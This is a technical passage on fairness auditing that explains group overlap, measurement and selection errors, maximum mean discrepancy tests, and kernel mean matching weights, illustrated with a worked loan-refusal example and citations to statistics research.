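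Groups can fail to overlap even in large samples. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, had records on 1.7 million Swiss employees, yet 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable man on at least one recorded feature. Occupation is probably part of the reason, since in the private sector 23% of women but under 3% of men worked in occupations where women held more than three-quarters of the jobs.

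Restricting the comparison to women with male counterparts lowered the estimated unexplained pay gap by 6% to 50%, depending on the method and how strict the restriction was. Part of that drop may come from removing the standard regression method's bad extrapolations of what comparable men would have earned. Part may also arise because the remaining women differ from those excluded. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend enforcing overlap on only the most important features, and deciding on this before estimating the gap. An auditor should likewise choose the features and the trimming rule in advance.

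Trimming keeps or drops each person outright. A more gradual alternative, which Pfohl and colleagues take from Cai and co-authors, weights both groups to a shared target

$$q(x) \propto \frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x) + p_B(x)},$$

where $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the shares of each group with features $x$. A kind of record counts for little in this target if it is rare in either group, and for nothing if it is missing from one. In the loan example the target is about 65% clean records and 35% other marks, and the gap is 6.5 points. These weights are far more stable than the usual ratio, but the result is harder to explain to a court, since neither A nor B has that mix of records.

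### Why overlap vanishes with many features

As discussed in the previous section, leaving out a legitimate feature can create a false disparity. But each added feature can make group membership easier to predict, and where membership is perfectly predictable, there is nobody in the other group to compare. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in studies that compare treated and untreated people, and the mathematics is the same if group membership takes the place of treatment.

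Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and we record independent yes-or-no features that are each true of 60% of A and 40% of B. A single feature is weak evidence of someone's group, since a yes multiplies the odds of belonging to A by only 1.5 and a no divides them by 1.5. But with 100 features, a typical member of A has 60 yeses and 40 noes, so the odds are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. An audit that weighted A to match B's mix of features would count this member as about a three-thousandth of a person. Real features are usually correlated, so the odds grow more slowly as features are added.

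D'Amour and colleagues work with a condition called strict overlap, under which everyone's probability of belonging to A lies between some number $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$. They prove that no classifier can then predict group membership with accuracy above $1 - \eta$. They also derive a limit on how many people survive trimming:

$$\text{share kept} \;\le\; \frac{1 - \text{accuracy of the best classifier}}{\eta}.$$

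Among the people kept, even the best guess at group membership is wrong at least a fraction $\eta$ of the time, so the classifier's overall error rate must be at least $\eta$ times the share of people kept. With the 100 features above, the best classifier is wrong about 2% of the time, so trimming at 10% and 90% can keep at most about a fifth of the people, and it actually keeps only 6%.

If strict overlap holds with a fixed $\eta$ as the number of features grows, and the features are not too strongly correlated, the difference between the groups' means, averaged across features, must shrink towards zero. An auditor with hundreds of weakly correlated features can therefore rely on strict overlap only if the groups have nearly equal means on most of them.

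To check for overlap, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the auditing features, test it on people it was not trained on, and plot the predicted probabilities for each group. If the two plots barely overlap, no choice of weights will make the groups comparable. If they overlap heavily, that is weaker evidence that the groups are comparable, because a better classifier might have told them apart.

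### Images and text

The thousands of pixel values in an image often reveal the group. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to predict age, sex, race or skin type from medical images. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). For sex, AUC ranged from 0.64 with retinal photographs to 0.99 with chest X-rays. For race, with white patients against all others, AUC was 0.94 and 0.95 in two chest X-ray datasets.

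People who read the data may overestimate how much two groups overlap. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two American hospitals. Their best model could still tell Black patients from white ones, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78, while 42 physicians who read the same kind of notes could not do so accurately. Many patients still overlap at those AUCs, but an auditor who relied on reading the notes would have expected much more overlap.

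When features nearly determine group membership, the groups are called separable. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a blind model can then behave as though it knew the group. The best prediction of an outcome $Y$ from features $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \sum_{s} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, s]\,\Pr(s \mid x),$$

and if $\Pr(s \mid x)$ is close to 1 for one group, the sum is just that group's own prediction. Controlling for $x$ will then seem to explain any difference in performance between the groups. The auditor might read this as reassurance, but it only means that no similar people were there to compare.

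An experiment by Jones and Glocker is consistent with models doing this. They relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy in the training data. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the resulting disease classifiers were not significantly less accurate. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group and was mostly unaffected for the other.

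D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information from the features, instead of dropping people, when that information predicts group membership but is not needed for the comparison. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, do this for questions such as whether polite emails get faster replies. The full text of an email shows whether it is polite, so no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same text. Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict the reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for those two predictions. This works if everything else that matters for the reply can occur in both polite and rude emails. For an audit of a diagnostic model, it may be simpler to match on a few facts, such as the patient's age and the radiologist's findings.

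### Features that mean different things

The recorded findings must mean the same thing in both groups. Adam and colleagues found that words such as "bruising", "redness" and "paleness" strongly predicted that a patient was white, though there is no clinical reason for these signs to be less common in Black patients. One possible explanation is that staff are worse at seeing them on darker skin. If so, matching patients on recorded bruising would pair Black patients who have unrecorded bruises with white patients who have none.

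In the loan example, suppose the credit bureau failed to record marks for 20 of B's 80 clean-record applicants, and the model refused 2 of these 20, the same 10% rate as for B's other clean-record applicants. By their true records, B has 60 clean applicants with 6 refusals and 40 marked applicants with 12. Weighting A to this true mix gives a refusal rate of $0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 32\%$, and the corrected gap is 14 points. Matching on the bureau's records gives a gap of only 8 points, because it treats the bureau's mistakes in B's favour as real differences between the groups.

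The auditor needs a second source to see whether errors are more common in one group, because no calculation on the table alone can show this. The source could be original court or loan documents for a random sample from each group.

### Errors in the sensitive attribute

Errors in recorded group membership usually make disparities look smaller. Suppose the bank records the wrong group for one applicant in five, at random. On average, the 48 clean-record applicants listed under A then include 32 from A and 16 from B, and the model refuses 8 of the 48. It also refuses 8 of the 72 listed under B. The difference in refusal rates among applicants with clean records falls from 10 percentage points to 5.6, and the corrected gap falls from 8 points to 4.

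Non-random errors can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. If A's successful applicants leave the question about race blank more often than its refused ones, A's refusal rate will look too high. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most auditing institutions lack complete demographic data and proposes nine items for them to disclose. An auditor can ask a random sample of people to state their own group and compare the answers with the records. For blanks, the auditor can calculate the largest and smallest gaps that any assignment of the missing people to groups would produce.

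### Who gets into the sample

Bellot and van der Schaar, in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test with Selection Bias*, imagine a city that wants to know whether an employment programme worked equally well for men and women. The participants were volunteers, and highly educated men were more likely to volunteer than women. The men earned more afterwards, but only because they were better educated. Accounting for education shows that the programme worked equally well for both.

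Their test weights the men by kernel mean matching so that their education is distributed like the women's. It then measures the distance between the two groups' earnings distributions, and reports a difference if that distance is larger than chance would explain. To try it out, they shuffled the records of 614 people from a study of an American employment programme into two groups, so that no real difference remained. They then removed people with high predicted earnings from one group and those with low predicted earnings from the other. With 5% of the records removed, an ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 95% of trials, and the weighted test did so in 5.1%, close to the 5% it was designed to allow. With 20% removed, the figures were 100% and 6%.

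The weights worked because the features behind the selection were in the data. When Bellot and van der Schaar hid some of those features in a simulation, every test they tried gave too many false alarms. They also caution that when the groups are men and women, the analyst must check how group membership relates to the features. In the city's case, past discrimination had shaped education, so matching on education has the same problem as matching on a credit record inflated by policing.

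In an audit of decisions, if selection into the sample depends only on group membership and the auditing features, it doesn't change each group's refusal rate at a given feature value, although it may change the mix of features. Selection on anything else can change those rates. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighted comparisons may then be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how selection worked.

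Suppose 150 people from B enquired about a loan, 120 with clean records and 30 with marked ones, and half of each kind had started their jobs within the past year. Bank staff talked 50 of these recent starters out of applying, 40 with clean records and 10 with marked ones, which left the 100 B applicants in the loan example. If all 150 had applied, the model would have refused 40% of the 60 recent starters with clean records and half of the 30 people with marked records, given the refusal rates in the previous section's employment scenario. That is $24 + 15 = 39$ refusals, or 26%, the same as A's weighted rate. The model would then have treated both groups alike, and the whole corrected gap of 8 points would come from the staff's advice.

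If the auditor's table includes length of employment, matching on it as well removes the gap. If it doesn't, the auditor can still ask the bank for each group's records of enquiries and of withdrawn or incomplete applications. Here they might show that everyone from A who enquired applied, but only two-thirds of those from B did.

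## Measuring the difference between groups with maximum mean discrepancy

If the groups overlap, the next step is to measure how much their features differ. Comparing the features one at a time misses differences in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together and gives a single number, the distance between the two groups' distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that minimize this distance.

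### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that gives a similarity score to two people with features $x$ and $y$. In the loan example, a simple kernel scores 1 if two applicants have the same credit record and 0 if they don't. For numerical features the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Two people one width apart score 0.61, and two people three widths apart score 0.01.

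A similarity score $k(x,y)$ is a kernel if it is symmetric and $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative for any people $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$. Each person $x$ then corresponds to a vector $\phi(x)$, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that $k(x,y)$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$. We don't have to compute these vectors, because the calculations use only $k$.

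The mean embedding of a group, written $\mu$, is the average of its members' vectors. With the same-record kernel, a clean record is the vector $(1, 0)$ and a marked record is $(0, 1)$, so the embeddings are just the shares: $\mu_A = (0.4, 0.6)$ and $\mu_B = (0.8, 0.2)$. The MMD is the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 = (0.4-0.8)^2 + (0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.32.$$

Applying the weights of 2 and 1/3 to A's applicants moves A's embedding to $(0.8, 0.2)$, the same as B's, so the MMD falls to 0.

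### Three averages of similarities

Multiplying out the squared distance leaves a formula with nothing in it but similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are random members of A, and $b$ and $b'$ are random members of B. In the loan example, two random members of A have the same record 52% of the time, two members of B 68% of the time, and one member of each 44% of the time. This gives $0.52 + 0.68 - 2 \times 0.44 = 0.32$ again.

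The Gaussian kernel works the same way. Take a width of 1 and two tiny samples, $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$, which might be numbers of missed payments. People one apart score $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$ and people two apart score $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The averages are

$$\text{within each sample: } \frac{1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607}{4} \approx 0.803, \qquad \text{between: } \frac{0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607}{4} \approx 0.587,$$

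and the squared MMD is about $0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.587$, or 0.432 before rounding the averages.

This estimate is biased upwards, because the averages within each sample include every person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. Leaving those pairs out gives an unbiased estimate, which here is 0.039. The two estimates differ this much because there are only four people. With the 200 loan applicants, the unbiased estimate is 0.312 instead of 0.32. Although it estimates a squared distance, the unbiased estimate can be negative, which means that the samples are very close.

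Both estimates compare every person with every other, so ten times as many people means about a hundred times as much computation. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster version that uses each person only once but needs more data to detect the same difference.

### The largest difference in means

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. Take a function $f$ of a person's features, and compare its mean in the two groups. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a certain class can produce:

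$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_A[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_B[f(x)]\big).$$

The kernel determines the class of functions and the size $\lVert f \rVert$ of each one. With a Gaussian kernel, the limit on size keeps the functions smooth, since a function that changes sharply over a short distance has a large $\lVert f \rVert$. With the same-record kernel, a function assigns one value to clean records and another to marked records, and the squares of the two values add up to at most 1. The difference between the group means is largest when the values are $-0.71$ for clean and $0.71$ for marked. That difference is 0.57, the square root of 0.32.

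With this definition, the MMD bounds the part of a raw gap that comes from different features. That part is the difference between two averages of A's refusal rate at each feature value, one taken over A's mix of features and the other over B's. It can be no larger than the size of the refusal-rate function multiplied by the MMD. In the loan example, the function is 0.2 for clean records and 0.5 for marked ones. Subtracting 0.35 from both values doesn't change the difference in means and leaves $-0.15$ and $0.15$, a function of size 0.212. The limit is $0.212 \times 0.566 = 0.12$, which equals the 12 points that weighting removed.

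The limit is usually looser with more features, and sometimes it is useless. For example, if a model refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 and nobody else, its refusal rate jumps at 600. The Gaussian kernel's class contains no functions with jumps, so a small MMD doesn't limit how much the features could still contribute to the gap.

The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a scaling factor, its value at a point $t$ is the average similarity of $t$ to A's members minus its average similarity to B's:

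$$f^*(t) \propto \mathbb{E}_A[k(a,t)] - \mathbb{E}_B[k(b,t)].$$

In the loan example, the witness function is $-0.4$ for clean records and $0.4$ for marked ones, so its sign shows which group has more of each kind of record. With many features, an auditor can calculate it for every applicant and read the files with the highest and lowest values. These files show what kinds of people are more common in one group, which is more useful in an investigation than the distance alone.

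### Which differences a kernel can detect

The simplest kernel for numerical features is the linear kernel, $k(x,y) = x^\top y$. With this kernel, a group's mean embedding is the vector of its feature averages, so the MMD between two groups is zero whenever their averages are equal.

Suppose that income and debt are each either one unit above average or one unit below. In one group, half the people have high income and high debt, and half have low income and low debt. In the other group, half have high income and low debt, and half have low income and high debt. Income has the same distribution in both groups, and so does debt, so the averages are equal and the MMD with a linear kernel is zero. But a model that refuses everyone with low income and high debt refuses half of the second group and nobody in the first.

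A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, and so are Laplace kernels, which fall off with distance rather than squared distance. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic because, as Gretton and colleagues note, it can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

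A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two groups have the same distribution. One way to prove this is to show that the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of features. If a universal kernel's MMD is zero, all of its functions have equal means in both groups. Every continuous function must then have equal means too, which is possible only if the distributions are the same. Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2010) worked out the exact relation between the two properties in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*.

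With a characteristic kernel, the MMD between two different distributions is always above zero, but it can be too small to notice. For the income and debt groups, a Gaussian kernel of width 2 gives a squared MMD of 0.155, and one of width 10 gives 0.0004. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, for a single feature, a very wide Gaussian kernel measures only the difference in averages, as a linear kernel does.

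### The permutation test

Two random samples from the same population will differ a little, so the auditor needs to know how large an MMD chance alone could produce. The standard method is a permutation test:

1. Calculate the MMD between the two groups.
2. Pool everyone, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the MMD between the shuffled groups, and repeat several hundred times.
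4. Conclude that the groups differ if the original MMD is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the groups come from the same distribution, their labels are interchangeable, so the MMD computed with the original labels has the same distribution as the MMD computed after a random shuffle. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this is why the test has an exact false-alarm rate.

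In the loan example, the pool has 120 clean and 80 marked records. About 3% of shuffles give a squared MMD above 0.05, and fewer than one in ten million reach 0.32, so the groups clearly differ.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the groups match than failing it is that they differ. If 53 of A's applicants and 67 of B's had clean records, the squared MMD would be 0.039. About 6% of shuffles would give a value at least that large, so a test at the 5% level would miss the difference. At A's refusal rates, that difference in records would still add 4 percentage points to the gap in refusal rates.

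More data would reveal this difference, but no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues explain why by treating 10,000 people drawn from a population as a second population. A sample of 100 from the second will usually contain no repeats, and it is then indistinguishable from 100 people drawn from the first.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the groups differ by at least some margin unless the data show otherwise. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests of this kind. They suit an auditor who wants to claim that two groups are alike. However, someone has to choose the margin, and a margin in units of MMD is hard to translate into percentage points of refusal rate.

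### Choosing the width

The kernel can't distinguish the groups if its width is very small, because each person is then similar only to themselves, or very large, because everyone is then similar to everyone else. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between people in the pooled sample, which they describe as a heuristic. For the samples $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$, the median distance is 1, the width used above.

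The rule can fail on coarse data. In the loan example, 10,300 of the 19,900 possible pairs consist of identical records, so the median distance is zero. The rule is also sensitive to units. If one feature is income in dollars and another is the number of open accounts, nearly all the distance comes from income, so the auditor should put features on a common scale first.

Even when the rule gives a sensible width, the resulting measurement can miss differences between samples. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) took numerical descriptions of music, audio and images, with 128 to 2,048 features each, and altered one of two samples in a known way. One change shifted the averages. Another rotated the data, which changed how the features varied together but kept their averages and total spread. The rotation was at least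 as large as the shift by a standard measure of distance.

With 780 items in each sample, the median rule detected the shift in all 20 runs but the rotation in at most 4. For music and audio, widths between about a fifth and a third of the median detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs. A width of a tenth of the median was too narrow and missed the shift in most runs. For images, no single Gaussian width was reliable, but a Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute differences detected the rotation in every run. The median rule also detected it in every run when each sample had 10,000 images.

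The income and debt groups differ in this way, and lenders look at combinations of features. An auditor with a few hundred applicants shouldn't rely on the median rule alone.

One remedy is to combine several kernels in a single test. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's combined test detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs on every kind of data, but took about 16 times as long to compute. But in *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that some random sets of 5 kernels did better than the full set of 20 they came from. Kernels that detect much the same thing add little, and a weak kernel can make a strong one less effective. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) discusses two more fundamental changes to the MMD test, which with a fixed kernel is not the best possible test against some natural kinds of difference.

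The auditor can copy the experiment to find out which differences a chosen kernel would miss. The auditor splits group B at random into two halves, alters one half in a way that would matter to a lender, and counts how often the test detects the change. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend reporting the sample size and the detectable changes alongside any kernel distance. For an audit, these seem more informative than the distance itself.

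### Many features

Adding features can make a difference between groups harder to detect. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) simulated two groups whose averages differed by one standard deviation on a single feature, then added features on which the groups did not differ. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, fell at every kernel width they tried. The median rule gave the best of those widths, but even with it the squared MMD shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of features. By their approximation, it is about 0.03 with 10 features and 0.004 with 100.

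Gretton and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results. According to Reddi and colleagues, one reason is that Gretton's simulation shifted the average of *every* feature, so each added feature brought new evidence of a difference. Real data can behave similarly. When Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in normal and tumour tissue, with 12,600 measurements per sample and only 25 samples from each group, their test missed the difference in 1% of trials.

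The result that applies depends on how many of the features differ between the groups. A long list of features does no harm if A and B differ a little in almost all of them, but if they differ only in credit record, adding fifty features that are alike in both groups could make that difference hard to detect.

### What a small distance leaves open

A small MMD means only that the groups are similar in the respects that one kernel measures, on the features it was given. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, encountered this limit when they trained a neural network to produce representations of people that don't reveal their sensitive attribute. They trained with Gaussian kernels of several widths because a single width might have missed group differences at other scales. On the Adult income records, classifiers could guess gender from the representations no better than chance. But in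 one version of the method, a new MMD test with a specially trained kernel could still detect a difference between men and women.

The MMD also gives no extra weight to the features that matter for the decision. Suppose 5% of A's applicants and none of B's have been bankrupt, and the model refuses every bankrupt applicant. On that feature alone, a kernel that scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise gives a squared MMD of $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$, compared with 0.32 for credit records. Yet if those applicants would otherwise have received loans, the difference in bankruptcies adds 5 percentage points to the refusal gap. An auditor should therefore check the features known to drive decisions, both individually and in the combinations that lenders use, even when the overall MMD is small.

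The MMD also cannot be used to judge whether a remaining gap is unjust, because it is calculated without the model's decisions. In the loan example, weighting brings the MMD on credit records to exactly zero but leaves a corrected gap of 8 points. The MMD would be zero whatever had caused that gap, and whether or not heavier policing had produced most of A's marks.

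## Computing the weights by kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching (KMM) finds the weights that minimize the MMD between a weighted group and the target distribution. It needs only the similarities between applicants, so it works even when no two have the same features.

### The quadratic programme

Huang and colleagues wrote KMM for a training sample and a test sample, which here become the group to be weighted and the target. Suppose group A has $m$ members with features $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and the target has $m'$ members with features $x'_1, \dots, x'_{m'}$. If person $i$ in A has weight $\beta_i$, the squared MMD is

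$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i\,\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{j=1}^{m'} \phi(x'_j) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying this out, dropping the part that doesn't involve the weights and rescaling gives the KMM programme:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\,\beta^\top K \beta - \kappa^\top \beta \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le \beta_i \le \beta_{\max} \text{ and } \Big|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i - 1\Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

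Here $\beta$ is the list of all $m$ weights, and $K$ is the table of similarities between members of A, with $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$. $\kappa_i = \frac{m}{m'}\sum_j k(x_i, x'_j)$ is person $i$'s total similarity to the members of the target, scaled for the sizes of the two groups. The cap $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest weight anyone may have. (Most papers call it $B$, but here $B$ is the name of a group.) The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how far the average weight may be from 1.

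The $\kappa$ term lowers the total when weight goes to people who resemble the target. The $K$ term raises it when weight is concentrated on people who resemble each other, so people of a kind already common in A each need less weight. Minimising the total is a quadratic programme, meaning that the total contains squares and products of the weights and the limits on the weights are linear. The problem is also convex, so any minimum a solver finds is the lowest.

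### Solving it for the loan example

Let A be the group to be weighted and B the target. With the same-record kernel, $\kappa_i$ is 80 for A's clean-record applicants and 20 for its marked ones. Give every clean-record applicant in A the weight $u$ and every marked one the weight $v$. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\tfrac12(40u)^2 + \tfrac12(60v)^2 - 80(40u) - 20(60v) = \tfrac12(40u - 80)^2 + \tfrac12(60v - 20)^2 - 3400.$$

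Both squares are zero when $u = 2$ and $v = 1/3$, the weights from the first section. They average 1, so they satisfy any tolerance, and any cap of 2 or more allows them.

Other weights also make the MMD zero, because only the totals for clean and marked records matter. For example, 20 of the clean-record applicants could get a weight of 4 and the other 20 a weight of 0. If all 8 refused applicants happened to be among the 20 with weight 4, A's weighted refusal rate would be 42%. If none of them were, it would be 10%. KMM doesn't use the decisions, so neither extreme is likely, but the auditor can avoid leaving the result to chance by merging identical rows before solving, or by adding a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pushes the solver towards equal weights for people with equal features.

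We can use a Gaussian kernel of width 1 to weight the first sample of missed payments from the previous section, $\{0, 1\}$, to match the second, $\{1, 2\}$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and a cap of at least 2, KMM gives the person with no missed payments a weight of 0 and the person with one a weight of 2. The squared MMD falls from 0.432 to 0.197. It can't fall to zero because nobody in the first sample has missed two payments, so KMM uses the nearest person as a substitute. That person's weight is twice the true importance weight for one missed payment, which is $0.5/0.5 = 1$.

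### The cap and the tolerance

Suppose the auditor sets the cap at 1.5 and the tolerance at 0. Clean-record applicants in A then have a weight of 1.5, and marked applicants must have 2/3 to keep the average at 1. After weighting, 60% of A has clean records, compared with 80% of B, and the squared MMD is

$$(0.6 - 0.8)^2 + (0.4 - 0.2)^2 = 0.08.$$

A's refusals come to $8 \times 1.5 + 30 \times \tfrac23 = 32$, so the corrected gap is 14 points instead of 8. The extra 6 points come from the difference in records that the capped weights did not remove. An auditor who didn't check the balance could easily report all 14 as unequal treatment.

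The reason to have a cap is precision. If a few people carry most of the weight, the result depends on a few decisions. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \beta_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \beta_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. (The formula is exact if the decisions are independent and all have the same variance.) With weights of 2 and 1/3, A's 100 applicants have an effective sample size of 60. With the cap at 1.5, it rises to about 86.

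In this case the cap does more harm than good. A refusal rate of 26% measured on 60 people has a standard error of 5.7 points, and a rate of 32% measured on 86 people has one of 5.0. The cap therefore reduces the standard error by 0.7 points but adds 6 points of bias.

Caps make more sense when the groups differ more. In *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026) took real features from Californian housing records and generated outcomes between 0 and 1 by a known rule, so they knew the true average in the target. They drew 256 records from each of two distributions, which they moved progressively further apart. At a fairly strong shift, raising the cap from 5 to 20 reduced the bias from 6.1 points to 0.1, but the effective sample size fell from 52 to 15. Raising the cap further did little to reduce total error.

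At the strongest shift, the largest true importance weight in a sample averaged 93. KMM with weights capped at 10 gave an effective sample size of 26, compared with 10 for the true weights, but its average error was larger (12.6 points against 10.1). A high effective sample size may mean only that the cap has kept the weights too small to match the target, so it is of little use unless the auditor also reports the remaining MMD.

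The tolerance $\varepsilon$ exists because even correct importance weights do not average exactly 1 in a sample. If a new sample of 100 from A contained 45 clean records instead of 40, weights of 2 and 1/3 would average 1.08. Huang and colleagues show that the standard deviation of this average is at most $\beta_{\max}/(2\sqrt{m})$, and suggest a tolerance of order $\beta_{\max}/\sqrt{m}$.

A loose tolerance can also weaken the cap. With a cap of 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.2, KMM gives A's clean-record applicants a weight of 1.5 and its marked applicants 1/3, for a total weight of 80. The weighted refusals are $12 + 10 = 22$, and dividing by 80 gives a refusal rate of 27.5% and a gap of 9.5 points. The clean-record applicants' effective weight is then $1.5/0.8 = 1.875$, which is above the cap. Dividing by 100 instead would give an incorrect refusal rate of 22% and a gap of 4 points. Setting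 the tolerance to zero avoids both problems, and I see no reason for an audit to do otherwise.

### Choosing the target

The auditor can also weight B to match A's mix of records, or weight both groups to match the mix in the pool of all 200 applicants, 60% of whom have clean records.

| Target | Clean records in target | A's refusal rate | B's refusal rate | Gap | Effective sample size (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
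| B's mix | 80% | 26% | 18% | 8 points | 60, 100 |
| Pooled mix | 60% | 32% | 26% | 6 points | 86, 80 |
| A's mix | 40% | 38% | 34% | 4 points | 100, 50 |

The model treats the groups differently only when an applicant has a clean record, so each gap is 10 points multiplied by the target's share of clean records. The capped weights of 1.5 and 2/3 equal A's weights for the pooled mix. They produced a gap of 14 points because B kept its own mix. If the auditor had also moved B to the pooled mix, the gap would have been 6 points.

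The choice of target can change which group seems worse off. Suppose the model refused 60% of B's marked applicants instead of 50%, so that it was harsher on A among applicants with clean records and on B among those with marked ones. Under B's mix, the gap would be $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points against A. Under A's mix, it would be $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, or 2 points against B.

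A's own mix is the natural target if the question is how much A's actual applicants lose from how the model treats A. B's mix suits the question of how A would fare with B's records. The pooled mix describes the bank's applicants as a whole, but it depends on group sizes, so if B had ten times as many applicants, the pool would look much like B. The auditor should choose the target, like the features, before seeing any gaps.

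### When KMM recovers the importance weights

If the auditor knew both distributions exactly, KMM would return the true importance weights. Huang and colleagues prove this when the distributions have common support and the kernel is universal. The importance weights turn A's distribution into the target's, which makes the MMD zero. With a universal kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so no other weights make it zero. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) judged the original proof of the universal-kernel step incomplete and gave a full proof in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*.

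With samples, even the correct weights leave some distance, because each sample differs by chance from its population. For a kernel that gives each person a similarity of 1 to themselves, Huang and colleagues show that this distance is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$\Big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\beta_{\max}^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m'}} .$$

KMM's own distance can't be larger than this if the correct weights satisfy its constraints, since KMM picks the weights with the smallest distance.

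For the loan example, with a largest weight of 2 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.83. The groups were only 0.57 apart before weighting, so the guarantee is uninformative at this sample size. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require about 6,900 people in each group, or about 139,000 if the largest weight were 10.

More features usually mean larger weights, even though the number of features does not appear in the formula. With ten independent yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of A and 40% of B, the largest importance weight is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The same guarantee would then require 4.6 million people in each group.

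Huang and colleagues caution that a small distance also does not mean that each person's weight is close to the true ratio. This matters less for an average such as a refusal rate, because the previous section's limit applies to the remaining bias if the refusal-rate function belongs to the kernel's class. In the capped example, that limit is $0.212 \times 0.283 = 0.06$, which matches the 6 points of bias found above. But the limit does not apply when an auditor reuses the weights within a subgroup, such as applicants who recently changed jobs, because the weights may balance the groups overall but not within that subgroup.

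Cortes and colleagues derive a limit on the errors in the weights themselves. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and the same kind of kernel, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\lVert \hat\beta - \beta \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\Big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\beta_{\max}^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m'}},$$

where $\hat\beta$ are KMM's weights, $\beta$ are the true ones, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some people in the group are nearly interchangeable. Two people with a similarity of 0.99 are enough to bring it down to 0.01 or less, which makes the limit at least ten times as large as it would be with an eigenvalue of 1. With identical credit records the eigenvalue is exactly zero and there is no limit at all, which is why weights of 4 and 0 could do as well as 2 and 2.

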